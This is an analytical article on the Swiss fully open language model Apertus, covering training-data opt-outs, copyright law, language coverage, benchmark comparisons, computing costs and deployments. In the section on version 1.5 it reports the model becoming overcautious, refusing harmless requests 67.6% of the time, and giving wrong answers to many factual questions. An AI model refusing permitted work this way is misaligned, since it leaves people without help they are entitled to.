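They also argue that respecting opt-outs barely affects a model's performance, so other developers have no excuse for ignoring them. Fan and colleagues, who include all three leads of Apertus, trained small models of 1.5 billion parameters with and without the blocked pages. Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained without the pages averaged 42.8% and the model trained with them averaged 42.5%. When the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, the average was 42.6%. Only medicine showed a consistent loss. Restoring the blocked medical pages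 late in training raised the score on a test of biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%.

This is good evidence that a developer can respect opt-outs without making its model much worse, although nobody knows whether that holds for a model the size of Apertus. It is less reassuring for publishers. Fan and colleagues think the models did well without news sites partly because they still trained on the same content republished elsewhere. If so, opting out did not keep the publishers' content out of the training data.

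The team applied a stricter rule to computer code and to the examples in the second training stage, accepting only material under licences that permit such use. In a trial with the 8-billion-parameter model, removing second-stage examples that lacked a suitable licence cut the score on MMLU, a broad exam in English, from 54% to 39%. Hernández-Cano and colleagues accepted the loss as necessary for responsible development.

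Applying the same rule to web pages would have come much closer to consent. But few pages carry an open licence, so the team would have had far less text, especially in small languages. The compromise is defensible, but the technical report goes too far in describing the model as "trained only on permissive content". Most of the web pages are presumably still under copyright, and their owners have simply not objected.

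### The law in the EU and Switzerland

European law also relies on opt-outs. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works for computer analysis if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not opted out. For online material, the opt-out must be machine-readable. Research organisations have a separate exception for scientific research, which owners cannot opt out of. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, including open-source models, to have a policy for respecting opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training data.

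The Apertus method fits this system reasonably well, though it is unclear what counts as machine-readable. An owner might reserve her rights in a site's terms of use, and a filter that reads only robots.txt would miss that.

Swiss copyright law has no general opt-out rule of this kind. Since 2020 it has allowed copying for scientific research when the researcher has lawful access to the work. The two universities might therefore have been free to ignore opt-outs in a pure research project, though it is less clear that the exception covers a model that companies may use commercially. Hernández-Cano and colleagues refer readers to David Rosenthal and Livio Veraldi of the law firm Vischer for a full assessment under Swiss law. Both advise the project, so their assessment is not independent.

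The project's legal claims have become more cautious. At the release, EPFL wrote that the team had developed Apertus "with due consideration to" Swiss data protection and copyright law and the AI Act's transparency rules. In June 2026 the project's home page, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*, went further, describing the model as "Built to meet EU AI Act requirements" under the heading "Compliant at Scale". By November the initiative's new home page, *Open weights, open data, open science*, used the heading "Responsible at Scale" instead and no longer referred to the AI Act. The initiative did not give a reason there.

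### How many languages

About 40% of Apertus's main training text is in languages other than English, a much larger share than in most models. Published counts of the languages range from 1,000 to over 1,800, mainly because they measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 1,868 | Combinations of language and script in FineWeb2, so a language written in two alphabets counts twice |
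| 1,811 | Languages in FineWeb2, and the source of "over 1,800" |
| "Over 1,500" | EPFL's figure in July 2025 for the languages in the training text, which it did not explain |
| "Over 1,000" | A looser figure that EPFL and the Swiss AI Initiative use in publicity |
| 149 | Languages in the second training stage |
| 94 | Languages in which the team tested the model |

The large figures are counts of languages that appear somewhere in the data, not of languages the model can use well. EPFL's July 2025 announcement originally said the model had "fluency" in over 1,000 languages, and an editor later changed the word to "capability".

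Most of these languages have very little text. Penedo and colleagues report that only 203 of the 1,868 combinations have at least 10,000 documents, and that many have fewer than 20. In 1,320 of them, more than half the documents come from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A model might learn to complete a Bible verse in such a language, but it would have little chance of learning how people discuss a tax form. The 40 largest languages in FineWeb2 supply nearly 98% of its documents. The other 1,770 or so supply the rest, which is very roughly 1% of the text used in Apertus's main training.

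The team tried to treat small languages fairly when it chose a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Tokenizers designed mainly for English cut other languages into more pieces, so the same sentence takes more computation and uses up more of the limited space a model has for text. The team compared four existing tokenizers on 55 languages and chose the one that spread these burdens most evenly.

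### What the language tests found

Apertus does well on some multilingual tests. On XCOPA, where a model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event, the 70-billion-parameter base model scored 69.8%, the highest of any model in the comparison, including larger open-weight ones.

Apertus had more mixed results on INCLUDE, a set of multiple-choice questions that test regional knowledge in the local language. The table compares Apertus with OLMo 2, a fully open American model whose developers did not aim to cover many languages, and with two open-weight models of about the same size.

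| Base model | INCLUDE, 44 languages | Extension, 45 more languages |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 57.0% | 38.5% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 50.6% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.1% | 43.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 69.7% | 44.5% |

Apertus clearly beats OLMo 2 on the first set. On the extension, it leads by a single point, and none of the four models does well, given that guessing among four answers would score 25%. Training on 1,811 languages seems to have helped little there. Its effect on the more than 1,700 languages the team did not test is still unknown.

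Apertus also did worse than a Meta model on questions about Switzerland. The team wrote a quiz on the country in English, German, French, Italian and Romansh. The instruction-following version of Apertus 70B scored 67.2%, and Meta's Llama 3.3 of the same size scored 74.3%. The team had gathered Swiss court decisions, parliamentary debates and Romansh texts that might have raised Apertus's score, but left them out of the main training to keep it "as neutral as possible".

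The special attention to Romansh, which has about 60,000 speakers and six main written varieties, therefore came in the second stage, for which the team prepared 46,923 examples. Nearly all of them involve translating lists of dictionary words or naming the variety a sentence is written in, and only about 1,500 are translations of sentences. Swiss German got about 6,000 examples. Bosselut told Herzog that the model could learn Romansh despite the scarcity of text because it had also learned Italian, which is similar.

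The translation tests partly support this. Apertus translated between German and all six varieties better than Llama 3.3 did, but its scores were much higher for translating out of Romansh than into it. The tests used BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. For Vallader, a variety spoken in the Lower Engadine, Apertus's best score was 38.6 into German and 12.2 from German. Scores for different target languages are not strictly comparable, but a gap that large suggests that Apertus reads Romansh far better than it writes it.

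## Whether universities can compete with company models

Apertus competes with models from companies that have far more computing power and money. That explains some of its weaknesses, but other fully open projects have done better in mathematics and programming.

### Computing time and money

The Swiss AI Initiative began with 10 million GPU hours on Alps, which has roughly 10,000 GPUs. That is enough to run the whole machine for about 42 days. The initiative now has about 20 million GPU hours a year, or about 23% of the 87.6 million that Alps can supply (10,000 GPUs × 8,760 hours).

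Training the first 70-billion-parameter Apertus took about six million GPU hours, a large amount by academic standards. The electricity alone cost over a million francs, according to *Compliant by design*, an article from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW).

The main training runs account for only part of the computing time a model needs. In the technical report on version 1.5, EPFL and its partners put those runs at about two million GPU hours, out of nine million set aside for the project. The rest had to cover experiments, later training stages and tests, among other things. The team also had to share the Alps supercomputer. When another project needed the whole machine for about two weeks, the team could train Apertus only at night and on weekends.

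The initiative also has a grant of 20 million francs. Fortune (November 2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had disclosed in a securities filing about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Comparing the two figures is a little unfair, because Anthropic's commitments pay for serving customers as well as for training, and the Swiss grant does not include the time on Alps. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, that time would be worth $40 million a year. Adding five years of it to the grant brings the Swiss total to about $225 million, and Anthropic's commitments are still about 4,000 times as large. Vetterli complained in 2024 that EPFL had no budget for AI, but no plausible increase in Swiss research funding would close a gap of that size.

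### The first tests and the reply to critics

Apertus drew harsh criticism within weeks of its release in September 2025. Some users called it "unusable", according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

In *Apertus tested*, written for the German technology site heise, Christian Winkler gave the larger model a series of short tasks. It counted two e's in "strawberry", which has one, and its description of heise's publishing house was only partly correct. In Ladin, a small language of the Dolomites, it repeated the same sentences, and it did not understand a simple question in Romansh. However, it explained a search algorithm in excellent French, with a working program, and translated a short text into Romansh well.

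Winkler tried only one or two prompts of each kind, and some of them are poor tests of whether the model is useful. Counting letters is hard for any LLM because it receives tokens, which usually contain several letters. The repetition was a more serious fault. The Apertus team later wrote that users of the first version complained mostly about text degenerating in long conversations, particularly when they switched languages. The team's benchmarks had not measured this.

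A tester in Singapore gave Apertus a harder task in iwant2study's *Apertus vs GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet*. The model had to write an interactive trigonometry lesson as a single web page, with sliders, moving diagrams and randomly generated problems. It repeatedly stopped at about the same point, leaving the code incomplete. The tester concluded that the model could not produce such a long answer, but a length limit on the chat service could also have cut it off.

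Ibrahim (2025) reported in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* that Apertus also reproduced the biases of large commercial systems. This is unsurprising, since Apertus learned from the same kind of web text that Vetterli had blamed for bias in 2023.

In Swissinfo's *Apertus critics "misunderstand" Swiss AI model*, Philippe Cudré-Mauroux, a computer scientist at the University of Fribourg, said that critics mistook Apertus for a Swiss ChatGPT because several websites had turned it into a chatbot. He described it as a base for developers, which researchers, companies and public administrations first need to adapt to their own tasks. He also conceded that Apertus could not match OpenAI's models in size or training data, and that its answers would be less accurate.

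This is a fair reply to anyone who expected a finished product, but the project was partly responsible for the confusion. The team trained an instruction-following version, and Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) invites the public to chat with the model on a site run by its "official international deployer". The reply also doesn't answer comparisons with Llama and Qwen, which are bases for developers to build on too. In the technical report on version 1.5, the Apertus team says it wants to close the gap between fully open and open-weight models.

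### What changed with Apertus 1.5

The team released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026, after training the existing 70-billion-parameter model on about two trillion more tokens and the smaller one on about four trillion more, including images and sound. Users can turn on a thinking mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering.

The table shows the team's own results for the instruction-following versions, with thinking modes off. Qwen3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is open-weight, and the others are fully open.

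| Test (score in %) | Apertus 1.0 70B | Apertus 1.5 70B | OLMo 3.1 32B | K2-V2 70B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 70.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 31.1 | 88.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 27.8 | 52.9 | 65.3 | 72.4 | 74.9 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 86.9 | 74.5 | 96.2 |
| Quiz about Switzerland | 67.3 | 69.8 | 61.4 | 71.2 | 74.3 |

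Apertus improved a great deal, especially at following instructions and mathematics. But Qwen3.5 beats it on all five tests, including the one about Switzerland, with well under half the parameters. The smaller Apertus did better against its rivals, scoring 87.1% on IFEval, compared with 84.3% for a Qwen model of about the same size.

Some of the new features work less well than they sound. Apertus 1.5 accepts up to 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as before. But on RULER, a test of finding and combining facts in long texts, the larger Apertus model's score fell from 91.7% with 8,000 tokens to 45.6% with 256,000. Qwen3.5 27B still scored 94.8% at that length.

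Apertus also has trouble with the Socratic test that Vetterli set for ChatGPT in 2023, which is knowing what it does not know. When the team asked about things that do not exist, the larger model declined to answer 87.9% of the time, up from 61.5% for version 1.0. But it gave wrong answers to 59.6% of short factual questions about real things, up from 54.0%, and declined only 17.1%. It also became overcautious in the last stages of training, which raised its refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones from 2.9% to 67.6%, though some of the requests in that test were arguably worth refusing.

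### A test on real questions

Liip, a Zurich digital agency, compared Apertus with OpenAI's models in a chatbot that answers questions about the city. For each question, a search program picks passages from the city's website, and the language model writes an answer from them. Liip asked each system the same 20 questions and scored the answers from 1 to 6.

Apertus 1.0 averaged 4.40, Apertus 1.5 averaged 4.70, and GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its OpenAI family, averaged 5.15. Luna gave the better answer to six questions, Apertus 1.5 to two, and they tied on twelve. Luna was also more faithful to the passages, scoring 0.80 against 0.61 on a scale where 1 is best.

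Apertus was at a disadvantage because Liip gave it half as much source text, to control costs, and used a different search program. When Apertus 1.5 failed to name the city's new mayor, Liip blamed mostly the search. The model did respond that it could not find the name, whereas version 1.0 had given the previous mayor's name.

Cost is a problem for Apertus. Liip paid about four times as much per token for the larger Apertus model as for Luna. A public body that wants a Swiss model for its own sake may accept the higher price, but Liip told Swissinfo that it had not yet used Apertus in any client project.

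### Whether resources and law explain the gap

Marcel Salathé of EPFL told an industry audience in May 2026 that Apertus was the best fully open academic model in the world, but that resource and legal constraints kept it from matching commercial ones. The claim that it was the best academic model is doubtful, because K2-V2, from a university in Abu Dhabi, beat Apertus 1.0 by 18 points on general knowledge and 45 on mathematics. K2-V2 scored very low on following instructions, but this may be partly because the testers turned off its thinking mode. Apertus is stronger in languages, though. The base version of Apertus 1.0 averaged 52.7% across six multilingual benchmarks, compared with 49.0% for the base version of K2-V2.

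Lack of computing power is a good explanation of why Apertus trails the leading companies' models, but not of why it trails OLMo. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, trained OLMo 3 with about 1.4 million GPU hours, less than a quarter of what the first large Apertus took. Yet on the 2025 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest, its successor OLMo 3.1 scored 78.8% with thinking turned on, while Apertus 1.5 70B scored 21.7%.

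Two other causes seem more likely. The Swiss team spent much of its training on languages other than English, which does little to improve a mathematics score in English. It also applied stricter rules to its data, which in an earlier trial had lowered its score on an English exam by 15 points. These were the team's choices rather than limits on what a university can build, and OLMo's results show that a model can be strong at mathematics even when its developers publish everything.

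Salathé's slides also rate countries out of 100. Switzerland gets 100 for talent, ahead of the United States at 90, but only 50 for computing capacity, where the United States gets 100. These are rough personal judgements, and Switzerland's 50 for computing looks too high given how much American companies are spending.

### The case for downloading a company's model

A hospital or canton that distrusts ChatGPT can download a company's open-weight model instead of Apertus and run it on its own machines. Such models are close to the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to calculate that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

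These estimates may make open models look somewhat better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may have tuned open-weight models to the public tests, or the questions may have leaked into the training text. The gap for Apertus is much larger. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Ticino company that builds on Apertus, told Swissinfo that version 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models when it came out.

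The best reason to choose Apertus on performance alone is how well it handles small Swiss languages. Bilingual raters scored translations from 0 to 100 without knowing which model had produced them. For translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, the smaller Apertus 1.5 scored 77.1, up from 51.8 for version 1.0. EuroLLM, a larger European model, scored 3.5, and the French model Ministral scored 0. The raters came from the Apertus team and its professional contacts, and they did not rate Qwen or any leading closed model.

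But the improvement came largely from targeted examples used late in training, which the team has published. Someone could use them to teach Romansh to a stronger open-weight model for a tiny fraction of what Apertus cost to train. If that worked, the examples would be the most useful Swiss contribution, and Switzerland would not need its own model for this purpose.

### What full openness adds in practice

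By September 2026, people had downloaded Apertus four million times, according to Swissinfo. The project's community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred adapted versions. Some of these users don't need a fully open model and could use an open-weight one instead.

Scientists have the clearest need for open models built by universities. To test whether its model copied training text, the team planted passages in that text, which researchers can't do with a model someone else has already trained. Researchers can also use weights saved during training to find out when an unsafe behaviour first appears. Other work needs only the finished weights and could use a company model such as Qwen. In one such study, researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to a widely used language, and translation of a related smaller language, such as Galician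 or Afrikaans, got worse.

AI Singapore chose Apertus as one base for SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages. AI Singapore representative Leslie Teo told Swissinfo that openness matters for research "when you need to know exactly what data was used". But AI Singapore also adapted models from other companies and institutions, so full openness was evidently an advantage but not a requirement.

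EPFL researchers used Apertus as one of the base models for MeditronFO, a fully open framework for building clinical models. Full openness lets an auditor check whether medical exam questions were in the training text. In its announcement of Apertus 1.5, EPFL calls MeditronFO the first framework of its kind but gives no test results, so the announcement is not evidence that the resulting models are accurate enough for a clinic.

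In Ticino, the cantonal migration office benefits most from the translation service based on Apertus. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy called the office's needs "almost the perfect embodiment of the model's strengths", though his company has a commercial interest in saying so. The Apertus team's tests on Swiss government texts give his view some support. From German into Italian, the smaller Apertus 1.5 scored 82.2 on an automatic measure of quality, and Google's Gemma 4, with almost four times as many parameters, scored 82.8. Apertus is therefore good enough for the job. Ticino's main benefit is keeping sensitive documents in-house by running the model locally, which it could also do with Gemma.

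Companies learn from millions of conversations that universities never see. Under a partnership with Proton, the Swiss company behind the assistant Lumo, Lumo users can volunteer feedback that the Apertus team will use to improve its model (Netzwoche, *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen*, 2026). The partners announced the arrangement in September 2026, too late for version 1.5.

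Building a model at a university also lets students learn how to train one, which they would not learn by downloading Qwen. Comparisons of finished models don't measure this benefit. SATW points out that few students anywhere get to work on a modern AI model during their studies, as students at EPFL and ETH Zurich can.

### Pooling resources

Universities could try to make up for their small size by working together. Five programmes as large as the Swiss one would together have 100 million GPU hours a year, slightly more than Alps could supply if it did nothing else. That total would allow a much larger model than Apertus, but would still be small next to what the leading companies have.

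Universities can save more by sharing finished work. The Apertus team took most of its text from collections that others had already cleaned. For version 1.5, it borrowed the Chinese model Emu3.5's program for turning images into tokens. It also used one of Alibaba's Qwen models to turn written conversations into speech for training. Universities can share work this way without a treaty, but they depend partly on companies continuing to publish their models.

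Formal cooperation has produced less so far. The International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN), whose launch Vetterli attended in Davos in January 2024, aims to give more people access to AI computing. This spreads computing power among more users, whereas a large model needs a great deal of it in one place.

The two Swiss schools also have an agreement with Stanford University, where researchers lead Marin, another fully open model. In the Apertus team's tests of base versions, Marin 32B scored 71.6% on general knowledge, compared with 67.0% for Apertus 1.5 70B, while Apertus led by 52.3% to 45.1% across the six multilingual benchmarks. A joint model could combine these strengths, but the partners do not seem to have produced one yet.

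About 50 organisations attended the Open-Source LLM Builders Summit in Geneva in July 2025, and the Swiss AI Initiative gave the September 2026 summit the motto "Blueprints for Global Collaboration". No shared training run is publicly known to have followed. The contributors to Apertus 1.5 came from eight institutions, all Swiss.
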